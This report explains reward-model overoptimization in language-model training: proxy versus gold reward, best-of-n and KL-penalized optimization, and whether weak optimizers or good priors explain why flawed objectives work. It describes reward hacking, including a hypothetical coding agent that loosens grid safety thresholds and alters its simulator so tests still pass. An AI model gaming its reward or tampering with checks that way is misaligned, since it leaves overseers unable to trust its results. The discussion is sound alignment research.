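# Reward-model overoptimization across model scale: weak optimizers or good priors?

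## How proxy reward and gold reward are measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to give answers that people like better. Paying people to judge every answer during this training would cost too much, so developers train a reward model on a sample of human judgments and use its scores instead. The language model being trained is the policy, and its score from the reward model is the proxy reward. Training the policy to earn a higher proxy reward usually improves its answers at first. With enough training, the proxy reward can continue to rise while the answers stop improving, and often they get worse. This failure is called reward-model overoptimization.

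This is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Overoptimization research may help explain why engineers have often had good results training systems on imperfect objectives. Their optimizers may have been too weak to find the flaws, or the models may have had good priors (tendencies towards some solutions before the data determine the answer) that led them to solutions on which the objective and the real goal agree. Experiments with reward models of different sizes offer some evidence, but how useful it is depends on what the experimenters measured.

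### Training a reward model from comparisons

The raw material is a set of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training from human feedback, explains, developers link these numbers to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

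P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of about 0.73 that the annotator prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training shifts the model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss, because only the difference between scores matters. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparing scores from two reward models requires putting them on a common scale first.

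A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, which is itself noisy. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons they checked. Their reward model was also biased towards long summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit a bias like this to raise its score without writing better summaries.

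### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The policy itself doesn't change, but combined with the selection step it acts like a new policy that gives high-scoring responses more often. A larger n means stronger optimization.

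In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. After many rounds, the policy can produce responses that it would almost never have written at the start, whereas best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and can only pick from the n responses it writes.

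Developers often hold the policy back with a penalty for drifting. The summarization researchers trained on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most trustworthy.

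### Optimization distance

Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))], with y drawn from π

The divergence is computed by sampling responses from the optimized policy, calculating how many times more probable each has become since the start, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A post by OpenAI describes a special case in which someone samples from the starting policy until a response lands in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single sample lands in that set, which is 4.6 nats if the probability is 1%.

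*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the pattern for most later work, plots its results against the square root of the KL divergence, called the optimization distance (d = √KL). For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

For best-of-n there is a formula that spares experimenters from estimating the divergence:

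KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks. Each possible response has a percentile u by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n draws falls below a percentile t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so the best draw's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best draw, log u averages −1/n, so the average log density is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

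At n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and d is 2.4. At n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, about 10 nats, and d is 3.2. Sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. Best-of-n is therefore a gentle optimizer that needs very many samples to reach long distances. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before true performance began to fall.

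The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one scored above the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula nearly matches the true divergence when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for longer answers but a poor one for one-word replies.

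KL distances are comparable along the curve of a single method, but a best-of-n policy and a reinforcement-learning policy at the same d have not necessarily undergone the same amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n does for a similar change in reward. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither its proxy reward nor its quality.

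### A gold model in place of human judges

Proxy reward cannot show whether the answers are really improving, so a second score is needed that plays no part in the optimization. The obvious source is human judgment, which the summarization researchers used. They trained policies against one reward model with varying optimization strength and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

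However, drawing such a curve from human judgments takes a lot of labor. Collecting the training comparisons for that project alone took thousands of labeler hours. A precise curve requires judgments at many optimization distances for many reward models, and each point needs many labels because the differences between neighbouring points are small.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by using a large reward model in their place. This gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. They treated the gold model's score, called the gold reward,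 as the truth within the experiment. It takes little compute and is available for every response.

To make the two scores comparable, they shifted each so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled gold reward to unit variance. They also rescaled each proxy so that its preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out comparisons, because the training labels recorded slight and strong preferences in the same way. After this rescaling, the proxy–gold gap (proxy reward minus gold reward at a given d) measures how much the proxy overstates the improvement in gold reward.

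*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests making the gold model larger than the proxy because a small model imitating a much larger one resembles the real situation, in which a reward model imitates human judgment that it cannot fully represent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this method, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

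Still, a gold model only stands in for human judgment, and its mistakes count as truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that errors may be correlated between reward models. If the proxy and gold models share an error, a policy can exploit it without any gap appearing between their scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) raises this concern about its own design, in which the gold model and proxies come from the same model family. One precaution is to use judges from several families. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) average two gold models built on different families, which agree with each other on 91.4% of a set of test pairs. They also check the combined gold reward against judges from another family, which agree with it on about 86% of pairs.

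### A widening gap and a turning point

In these experiments, the proxy–gold gap widens as d grows, and gold reward reaches a peak, the turning point, and then falls. Writers often conflate these two observations. If proxy reward keeps rising, a fall in gold reward must widen the gap, but the gap can also widen while gold reward is still rising, if proxy reward rises faster.

In a toy case from Gao and colleagues, proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent noise, and gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Selecting responses for high proxy reward then selects equally for high gold reward and for high noise. Responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and those with a proxy reward of 4 have an average gold reward of 2. The gap between proxy and gold reward doubles from 1 to 2, but average gold reward also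 rises, and under these assumptions it always rises with harder selection.

A similar separation appears in trained models. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four pairings of policy and reward model, with a mild KL penalty. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, which mostly levelled off. In one 600-step run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, with no statistically significant drop, while the unmatched share of the proxy gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far a policy can drift. An exploratory run with a looser penalty showed a somewhat larger fall in gold reward, of 0.067 standard deviations compared with at most 0.007 under tighter penalties. Gold reward may therefore have stayed flat only because training stopped before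 the policy had drifted far enough for it to drop.

The literature uses "overoptimization" loosely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, takes the size of the gap as the degree of overoptimization. By that standard the toy case is badly overoptimized, even though every further step of selection improves the answers. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimization as a decline in actual quality, then immediately discusses the growth of the gap. Aouad and colleagues define it more strictly, as a regime in which raising proxy reward lowers true reward. This report uses their definition, so overoptimization begins at the turning point.

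### One riddle, up to 30,000 samples

Gao and colleagues published the winning best-of-n answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxy reward model had 12 million.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
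| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10, the response with the highest proxy reward is the correct answer to the riddle, a sponge. At n = 1,000, it is a sentence about tornadoes that does not answer the riddle. Between these two values of n, the proxy reward of the top response rises from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold reward falls from 0.48 to −0.34.

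In the last rows, gold reward recovers at n = 3,000, and at 30,000 the gold model, like the proxy, scores a wrong answer (the pothole) above the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that gold scores for an individual question follow a less clean trend than averages over many questions. The turning points they report come from such averages.

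## Two explanations of why imperfect objectives work, and what each forecasts

The turning points that Gao and colleagues measured show that a proxy can become unreliable when optimized hard enough, but they don't explain why imperfect objectives so often give good results in practice.

This report calls the two possible reasons given earlier the weakness explanation (weak optimizers) and the prior explanation (good priors). The contrast is this report's own framing, and none of the researchers cited below poses the choice in these terms. They hold views close to one side or the other, but most were working on a different question.

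### Optimizers too weak to find the flaws

The weakness explanation runs as follows:

1. A proxy can agree with the real goal on ordinary outputs and still give very high scores to some bad ones.
2. Those bad outputs are rare, so an optimizer finds them only by searching widely.
3. The optimizers that engineers have used so far have searched too little to find many of them.
4. Past success therefore comes from limited search, and it is poor evidence of how the same proxies would hold up against stronger optimizers.

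If this is right, better optimizers will bring trouble unless objectives improve as well, and the trouble may come without warning.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, explain why a proxy might fail without warning. Under weak optimization, people may be unable to see the proxy failing. Stronger optimization can then push the system into a very different domain, where the old correlation between proxy and goal no longer holds. They describe four ways in which a proxy can fail and suggest that these tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. The first is selection for noise, as in the earlier toy case, and the last is deliberate manipulation of the proxy by an intelligent agent. Dealing with the early failures therefore teaches an engineer little about the later ones. Gao and colleagues similarly note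 that their models were not capable of manipulating a reward model, and that the trends in their curves may no longer hold for models that are.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment well and chooses whatever policy leads to the outcomes with the highest proxy reward. Under their assumptions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent could reduce the outage count by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

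The same model also explains past success. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information about the designer's wishes can be useful if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its default behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues similarly, but without the formal model, that a trained system may behave roughly as intended in many situations and still fail badly under strong optimization pressure.

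Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a flaw in the proxy once they know about it, but argue that there are far too many possible flaws to list in advance. Their estimate of how much information a safe proxy would need assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so designers who learn that one outcome is bad learn nothing about the others. They then relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalization within a group and none between groups. They argue that a safe proxy would still need a prohibitive amount of information if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

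Real models may generalize much more broadly than the theorem assumes. A reward model might learn from a few examples that tampering with a safety test is bad, and then give low scores to kinds of tampering that no annotator saw. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, so it cannot show that the good-priors explanation is wrong.

### Priors that favour good solutions

Curve fitting illustrates what a prior does. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten data points. A curve with ten adjustable parameters can hit all ten, but it often swings wildly between them. A neural network with ten thousand parameters could swing in many more ways, yet after ordinary training it usually hits the points and stays smooth. The data are the same, so the difference must come from the biases of each model and its training procedure.

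Applied to imperfect objectives, the argument is:

1. The training data and the proxy leave many solutions open. Some serve the real goal and others exploit flaws.
2. Which solution training finds depends on the model's prior, which comes from its architecture, its pretraining and the training procedure.
3. Large pretrained models have priors that favour solutions on which the proxy and the goal agree.
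4. Imperfect objectives have therefore worked because the bad solutions were unlikely from the start, and they should go on working under considerably more optimization.

On this view scale helps, because larger models with more pretraining have better priors.

Few researchers would dispute the first two premises. The argument depends mostly on the third, which the reward-model experiments seem to give some support. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They read the slower decline with larger reward models as "smooth improvements in model robustness". This is an optimistic reading of the size effect, but robustness could come from something other than a good prior. A larger reward model might simply have more capacity to represent what the gold model rewards.

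Demski and Garrabrant question whether any prior, however good, can be trusted to spot the problems in a proposal that an optimizer has selected to look good to that prior. They argue that human judgment could not be trusted in those conditions, so even a perfect copy of it couldn't be either.

Another difficulty arises when the objective is wrong in a consistent direction. If annotators regularly prefer answers that look right to answers that are right, the highest-scoring solution is one that looks right. A good prior starts training far from that solution, but a thorough enough optimizer will still reach it. Stopping training early, while the prior still dominates, could prevent this, but then the good result depends on limited search, as the weakness explanation holds.

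### A prior in the reward model and a prior in the policy

Two models take part in this kind of training, and each has a prior.

The reward model's prior determines how it extends a finite set of comparisons to responses that nobody compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose that in every training comparison the better answer is also the longer one. "Longer is better" and "more informative is better" might then fit the data equally well, and rank answers differently only when a policy starts to write very long ones. Capacity seems to affect which rule a model learns. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

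Pretraining also affects how a reward model scores answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models of similar size, one from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, using the same comparisons and settings. Each reward model then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based model to words about love and relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

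This is good evidence for the second premise of the prior explanation, that the prior affects which solution training finds. It is not evidence for the third, since neither love nor achievement is the correct answer. Christian and colleagues also compared the underlying language models directly and found that the difference between the two families generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters, so scale made these priors stronger but not more alike.

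The policy's prior is how likely it is to write each response before optimization. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that this behaviour may be hard to overwrite, because pretraining uses most of the computation and data that go into a model. It cites work in which models reverted to tendencies from pretraining after further training. This persistence helps only if the tendencies are good, and some may not be, because the pretraining text includes fiction about AI systems and technical discussions of reward hacking.

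Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to reach its turning point sooner, but it did not. One hypothesis they offer is that a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately, so it starts from a better prior without optimizing any harder.

The policy's prior and the reward model's prior can each compensate for flaws in the other. An error in the reward model does no harm until the policy produces a response that triggers it, so a badly flawed reward model can go unnoticed if the policy rarely produces such responses. A reward model that generalizes well can also limit a policy's tendency to produce bad responses.

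### KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update

The KL penalty gives the policy's prior a precise mathematical role. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the usual objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

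where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

for a given prompt x. The first term does not depend on the policy being trained, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities given evidence. The starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the revised distribution. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

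Suppose a reward model's only flaw is that it scores one worthless answer 5 points above all the others, which it scores equally. The starting policy writes the worthless answer once in a million times. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 148, so the trained policy writes it only about once in 6,700 times. With β = 0.5 the trained policy writes it 2% of the time, and with β = 0.25, 99.8% of the time. If a better starting policy writes the answer once in a billion times, the trained policy writes it about a third of the time at β = 0.25, but 99% of the time at β = 0.2.

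Both explanations apply to this example. At β = 1 the result is good because the flawed answer started out very unlikely and the optimization was mild. The better prior lets the developer optimize harder before the flawed answer dominates, but it does not remove the flaw.

The formula also separates two kinds of weakness. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target. If a training algorithm falls short of π*, a better algorithm would find more of the reward model's flaws. Once the algorithm reaches π*, improving it further changes nothing unless the developer also lowers β. The weakness forecast therefore depends partly on how much restraint developers choose to keep and partly on how good their algorithms become.

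Korbak and colleagues come close to the prior explanation in discussing why this kind of training works. Maximizing reward without a penalty makes a language model repeat a few high-scoring texts, while some methods that steer a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the training succeeds because it matches a distribution that includes the prior, rather than because it maximizes reward. However, they were mainly concerned with the loss of fluency and variety, which would occur even with a perfect reward function, and were not trying to explain why flawed reward functions succeed.

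The Bayesian reading fits actual training only loosely. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning experiments. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the prior matters only because training stops before the policy gets there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping at a chosen KL divergence is an implicit form of KL regularization, and that explicit penalties often make little practical difference by comparison. It expresses doubt that the formal result carries over to early stopping, although it treats such results as only suggestive of practice in any case.

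### Why a short optimization distance is ambiguous

Good results at a small optimization distance have two possible causes. The optimizer may have searched too little to find the reward model's flaws, or the starting policy may have been good and the optimized policy is still close to it.

Quantilization, a method Demski and Garrabrant describe, shows how the two causes combine. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, meaning that the proxy's average error on those actions is at most c. It then ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction f. In the worst case, all the error lies in that top fraction, so the proxy overestimates the chosen action by at most c/f on average. With f = 1%, the bound is 100c.

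Picking from the top fraction f gives a KL divergence of −log f, so the bound can also be written as c · e^KL. Here c depends on how well the proxy works on the starting distribution, and e^KL depends on the amount of selection. Either factor could make the product small, and we cannot tell which one did from good results alone.

A given distance can also mean different things for different starting policies. In the example of the worthless answer, a policy that always gives that answer is 13.8 nats from the first starting policy (d = 3.7) and 20.7 nats from the better one (d = 4.6), because the better one was less likely to give it. Gao and colleagues also note that a tiny but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

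Raising the KL penalty cannot separate the two explanations, because it both limits the search and keeps the policy closer to the prior. Best-of-n allows a cleaner comparison. An experimenter can draw the same number of samples from two starting policies and score them with the same reward model. The amount of search is then equal, so any difference in how gold reward changes comes from the starting policies. Changing the reward model while keeping the policy and n fixed isolates the effect of the reward model.

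### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | Weakness explanation | Prior explanation | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More optimization | The gap widens and gold reward eventually falls | The gap widens slowly, and the turning point comes late or beyond practical reach | Yes, on how soon |
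| Larger reward model | Helps only if the proxy becomes more accurate, so that flaws are harder to find | Later turning point, even at equal accuracy on ordinary comparisons | Only at equal accuracy |
| More comparisons | Later turning point, because fewer flaws remain | Later turning point, with less depending on the prior | No |
| Larger policy | Earlier turning point and wider gap, if the larger policy searches better | Better start, and a turning point that is no earlier | Yes |
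| Different pretraining, equal size | Little change if the search and the proxy's accuracy stay the same | The gap and turning point can change substantially | Yes, most clearly |

A turning point by itself is evidence against only an extreme version of the prior explanation, in which good priors make the amount of search irrelevant. Measuring how far the turning point moves when something else changes is more useful.

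The row on reward-model size is hard to interpret because a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons is usually also more accurate, and higher accuracy would delay overoptimization on either view. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their sizes. If so, greater size helps only by improving accuracy. A defender of the prior explanation could reply that a good prior let the larger model reach that accuracy with so little data.

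More comparisons should help in either case, but perhaps only a little. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the KL budget that a reward model can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats.

Varying pretraining is the clearest test because it can change what a model favours without changing its size. It works best when the experimenter varies one model's pretraining at a time, because otherwise a better result could come from either the reward model's prior or the policy's.

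Both explanations can be partly true, since a prior can make flaws rare while limited search keeps the optimizer from finding the ones that remain. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a case that combines them, in which human goodness exists in the pretrained model but sufficiently capable models can eventually get around developers' tests. The forecast then depends on whether better reward models reduce the error in a proxy as fast as stronger optimizers reduce the amount of error it can safely contain.

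We can't tell from the history of machine learning which has mattered more, because in each new generation of models developers have usually increased policy size, reward model size, pretraining and optimization together. All of these can move the turning point.

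## What theory says about when the gap widens and when true reward falls

Developers usually change many things at once, but a mathematical model lets researchers vary the proxy's errors and the amount of optimization separately. In some models the gap widens forever but gold reward never falls, while in others the proxy becomes useless at a tiny optimization distance. The result depends on how often the proxy makes large errors and which responses they affect.

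### Independent noise

The earlier toy case, in which gold reward and noise had equal variance, follows a general rule. Let X be the gold reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, and let the proxy reward be X + Z. For normal variables, the average of X at a given proxy reward lies on a straight line through zero. The slope of that line is the covariance of X with the proxy, divided by the proxy's variance. The covariance is Var(X), because the error is independent of X, and the proxy's variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). Therefore

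average gold reward = proxy reward × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When gold reward has a variance of 1 and the proxy's error has a variance of 1/3, the real share of any proxy gain is 1/(4/3), or 75%. Responses with a proxy reward of 2 therefore have an average gold reward of 1.5.

The same rule shows how reward changes with optimization distance. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so at distance d the proxy reward can rise by at most √2·d standard deviations. In this example, proxy reward then grows as 1.63d, gold reward as 1.22d and the gap as 0.41d. All three grow linearly, so the gap keeps widening and gold reward never falls.

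Demski and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest players will usually be less skilled than their height suggests, but the team still does better than it would by drafting at random. Gao and colleagues show that the rule also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within narrow bounds. Since gold reward fell in their experiments, they conclude that either the noise violated these assumptions or some other kind of failure also occurred.

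### Calibration changes the gap but not the turning point

Multiplying the proxy in this example by 0.75 closes the gap, since a proxy reward of 2 becomes 1.5, the average gold reward of those responses. Yet best-of-n would still pick the same responses. In KL-penalized training, multiplying the reward by 0.75 is equivalent to dividing β by 0.75, so the ideal policy follows the same path but reaches each point at a different β. Gold reward at each optimization distance stays the same, and so does the turning point.

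*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Because this proxy ranks every response correctly even though all its scores are wrong, best-of-n under it cannot make true reward decline. Imperfection alone also does not determine the shape of the true-reward curve. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

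The size of a gap therefore means little unless the proxy is calibrated. In the noise model, a proxy calibrated on ordinary responses stays calibrated at every distance, because the relation between proxy and gold reward is linear. If a calibrated proxy still develops a gap, the relation probably stops being linear somewhere beyond the ordinary responses. This test is only approximate for the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who matched preference probabilities rather than average gold rewards.

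### A proxy with a correct prior

Demski and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, and they advise using Bayes' rule. In the noise example, this means multiplying the score by 0.75. Someone who knows how gold rewards are distributed will suspect that a high score is partly luck, and will estimate a gold reward of 1.5 on seeing a score of 2.

Aouad and colleagues prove a much more general version. Suppose that the reward model scores each response with its posterior mean, which is its average gold reward over all the gold reward functions that could be true, weighted by how probable each one is given the comparisons. Suppose also that the prior is correct, so that the true gold reward function is a random draw from the distribution that the reward model started with. Then

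E[gold reward of the chosen response] = E[proxy reward of the chosen response]

for any policy that chooses using only the comparisons, the prompt and its own random numbers.

The proof starts by fixing the comparisons. The policy's choice then gives no further information about the gold rewards, because it depends on nothing else related to them. If the policy picks response i, the average gold reward is the posterior mean for i, which is also the proxy reward of i. Averaging over responses and datasets gives the equation.

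This argument does not depend on how hard the policy searches, so expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are equal at any optimization distance. Loosening the KL limit cannot lower the highest expected proxy reward a policy can reach, so it cannot lower the best policy's expected gold reward either.

The posterior mean achieves this by averaging over the possible gold rewards, weighted by their probability. Suppose that, given the comparisons, a strange response is equally likely to have a gold reward of 10 or −10, while a plain response certainly has 3. The posterior means are 0 and 3, so the optimizer chooses the plain response. If a reward model happened to learn the higher value for the strange response, it would score that response at 10, and the optimizer would choose it.

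No other theoretical result supports the prior explanation so directly, because with a good enough prior the strength of the optimizer stops mattering. Aouad and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves, since they use the equation as a step in a proof about data. It also rests on demanding assumptions:

- **The prior is correct.** Ordinary training finds one set of parameters that fits the comparisons and does not average over every possibility. Some mistakes are mild. If the noise variance is really 1 but the reward model assumes 1/3, it multiplies scores by 0.75 when it should use 0.5, so the gap widens but gold reward still rises. A prior that rules out the true explanation of the data can do much more damage.
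- **The labels come from the gold reward.** They may be noisy if the reward model knows the form of the noise. Annotators with a consistent bias that the prior leaves out would break the equality.
- **The policy knows nothing else about gold reward.** Aouad and colleagues also assume that the starting policy is blind to reward, whereas pretrained language models already favour good answers. A capable policy might also know which of its answers only look good.
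- **Prompts and comparisons carry no hidden information.** The responses available for a prompt must not depend on their gold rewards, and whoever chose the pairs to compare must not have known those rewards. This excludes an attacker who writes prompts to bring out flattering but bad answers.

The third assumption bears on Demski and Garrabrant's doubt that any prior can be used to evaluate proposals selected for scoring well under it. Such selection does no harm on average if the prior is correct and the optimizer has no private knowledge. Their doubt applies when either condition fails, and a very capable optimizer is likely to have private knowledge.

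The equality also holds only on average over the gold reward functions that the prior allows. In any one case the proxy may overstate or understate the gain, and an experiment with a single gold model covers only one case.

### How much gold reward the data can support

Aouad and colleagues use this equality to study how much gold reward a limited number of comparisons can yield. They imagine a large stock of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p represents how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another. With a KL budget of K and M comparisons, the average gain in gold reward is at most

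σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, σ√(2K), is the furthest the mean of a normal distribution can move for a given K, as in the noise model. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are possible answers to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing among the rest gains nothing on average. The best of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit.

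For 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is log(600,001), or about 13.3 nats, if p = 1. If p = 0.01, the limit is about 8.7 nats, the same as for 3,000 comparisons at p = 1, and the highest possible gain falls from 5.2σ to 4.2σ. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 1.6 million samples to reach the higher limit and about 16,000 to reach the lower one.

For large budgets and datasets, comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses and choosing a suitable proxy comes within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling. The ceiling also holds for noisy labels, and the predicted growth with M closely fitted experiments by Aouad and colleagues.

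They advise setting K close to log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization. But the bound is only an upper limit on gains. If the proxy is the posterior mean, gold reward levels off once the budget exceeds the data limit. The theory therefore explains a plateau better than a fall.

It also leaves out most of what a pretrained reward model might contribute. Because gold rewards are independent across responses, learning that one response is good gives no information about a similar one. Only p represents generalization, and in a very simplified way.

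### Rare responses that score too high

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how gold reward can fall. A policy gives three responses with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common responses in the right order but scores the rare response highest, even though it is the worst. Under the starting policy, proxy reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88, so the proxy would look good in an ordinary test.

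Best-of-n on this example gives the following averages:

| n | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

True reward peaks at n = 4, where selection mostly replaces the mediocre response with the good one. With 200 samples, the rare response almost always appears, and it always gets the highest proxy score.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for this kind of failure, in which optimization leaves the range where proxy and goal were correlated. They say regressional Goodhart differs from extremal Goodhart as interpolation differs from extrapolation, and they consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

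An error's effect also depends on where it falls in the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that misrank different parts of the quality range. When a proxy reversed the order of the best responses, results could look acceptable at small KL, but the win rate collapsed as KL grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly did nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL. Accuracy on comparisons of mostly ordinary responses can therefore be a poor guide to how a proxy will perform under optimization.

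### Running out of harmless improvements

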